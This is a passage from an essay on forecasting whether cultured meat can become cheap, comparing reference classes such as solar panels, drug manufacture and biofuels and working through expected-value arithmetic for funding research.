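Bruce Friedrich, who founded GFI, also argues from the mistakes of past sceptics, citing aeroplanes, cars, internet commerce and AI. His own record is better than that argument might suggest, since his 2018 forecast of expensive products within two to three years is one of the ten that Dullaghan counted as correct. He now says that if cultured meat never matches the price of ordinary meat, the reason will be poor execution rather than impossible science. Humbird could agree with that. The dispute is about whether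 anyone can build the factories and buy the nutrients cheaply enough, and examples like aeroplanes don't help to settle it.

### Choosing a reference class

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of what to compare cultured meat with. Swartz chose solar panels, and Humbird chose drug manufacture. Other critics point to biofuels and genetically modified crops, whose production has stayed limited.

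GFI estimated that cultured meat needed about thirteen doublings of capacity to supply the premium market. Suppose it costs $100 a kilogram now, and each doubling cuts the cost by as much as a doubling did in some other industry.

| Reference class | Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after 13 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 20% | $5.50 |
| Offshore wind | 10% | $25 |
| A technology that does not get cheaper | 0% | $100 |

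Whoever chooses the row has more or less chosen the answer. A few rules make the choice less arbitrary:

1. State exactly what the forecast is about. Selling a luxury pâté at a profit and replacing a tenth of the world's meat need different comparisons.
2. Compare the causes. Rethink Priorities asked both sides to explain what made their favourite example succeed or fail, and whether the same thing applies to cultured meat.
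3. Define the class by features that people could see in advance, and include every member that failed.
4. If several classes seem reasonable, report the whole range of answers.

Solar panels are a poor comparison for cultured meat under the second rule. They need no nutrients, which make up $22 of Humbird's $37 cost estimate. If the cost of equipment and buildings fell by 95%, as solar prices would over thirteen doublings, and nothing else changed, the total would still be about $26. Nutrients may get cheaper too, but that depends on different factories and materials.

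Drug manufacture is a good guide to how animal cells grow and how easily a batch gets contaminated. It is less useful for judging ingredient prices, because drugs can sell for so much that their makers have had less reason to look for cheap ingredients. Like cultured meat, biofuels are made from crops and must compete with a cheap commodity, but making them does not require growing animal cells in sterile tanks.

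No single reference class fits cultured meat, so it makes sense to split the problem up. A forecaster could use drug manufacture to judge the cells, the history of animal-feed ingredients to judge the amino acids, and earlier new foods to judge what shoppers will accept. This still takes judgement, but other people can check each part separately.

### Paying for a long shot

Swartz ended his essay by calling cultured meat "an asymmetric bet worth taking". He meant that a fairly small investment might prevent enormous harm from climate change, pandemics and antibiotic resistance. This is a much better argument than the one about pessimists, because it can be sound even if the pessimists are probably right.

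Suppose a $100 million research programme would raise cultured meat's chance of success from 4% to 5%, and success would be worth $50 billion to the world.

expected gain = increase in the chance of success × value of success − cost

The programme raises the chance of success from 4% to 5%, and only that increase counts towards its value. One per cent of $50 billion is $500 million, and the programme costs $100 million, so the expected gain is $400 million. On these figures, someone who is 95% sure that cultured meat will fail even with the programme should still support it.

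The trouble is that supporters usually supply the figures.

| | Increase in chance | Value of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' figures | 1 point | $50 billion | $400 million |
| Value really ten times smaller | 1 point | $5 billion | −$50 million |
| Effect really ten times smaller | 0.1 points | $50 billion | −$50 million |
| Both | 0.1 points | $5 billion | −$95 million |

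Errors this large are easy to make. For example, the value of success depends on people eating cultured meat instead of ordinary meat, rather than in addition to it. Rethink Priorities assumed they would but warned that this might be false. Choosing between proposals makes the problem worse, because a funder who picks the proposal with the highest expected gain out of a hundred will tend to pick one with an exaggerated estimate. This is another selection effect, but this one favours optimists.

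A positive expected gain also doesn't justify funding cultured meat if the money could do more good elsewhere. The Rethink panel considered how impartial evaluators in 2036 would judge $10 million spent on cultured meat during the 2020s. It gave a 36% chance that they would think the money better spent on cultured meat than on plant-based meat, and a 22% chance that they would prefer it to Open Philanthropy's usual grants for farmed animals.

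These figures suggest that the money would probably do more good elsewhere, but they do not prove it. If one grant has a 20% chance of doing $1 billion of good and another is certain to do $100 million, the first will do less good four times out of five, but twice as much on average.

Funders can reduce the risk by paying for a cheap test first. Suppose a $5 million study of low-cost nutrients has a 10% chance of a good result. The $100 million programme would add ten percentage points to the chance of success after a good result and nothing after a bad one. Funding the programme only after a good result keeps the average benefit at one percentage point but cuts the average cost from $100 million to $15 million. The plan would then be worthwhile even if success were worth only $5 billion.

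Dullaghan favoured something similar, although his own count had made the industry's promises look poor. In 2022 he wrote that he would be willing to spend up to $10 million on prizes and lobbying for public research on materials, sterility and cheap plant-based nutrients.
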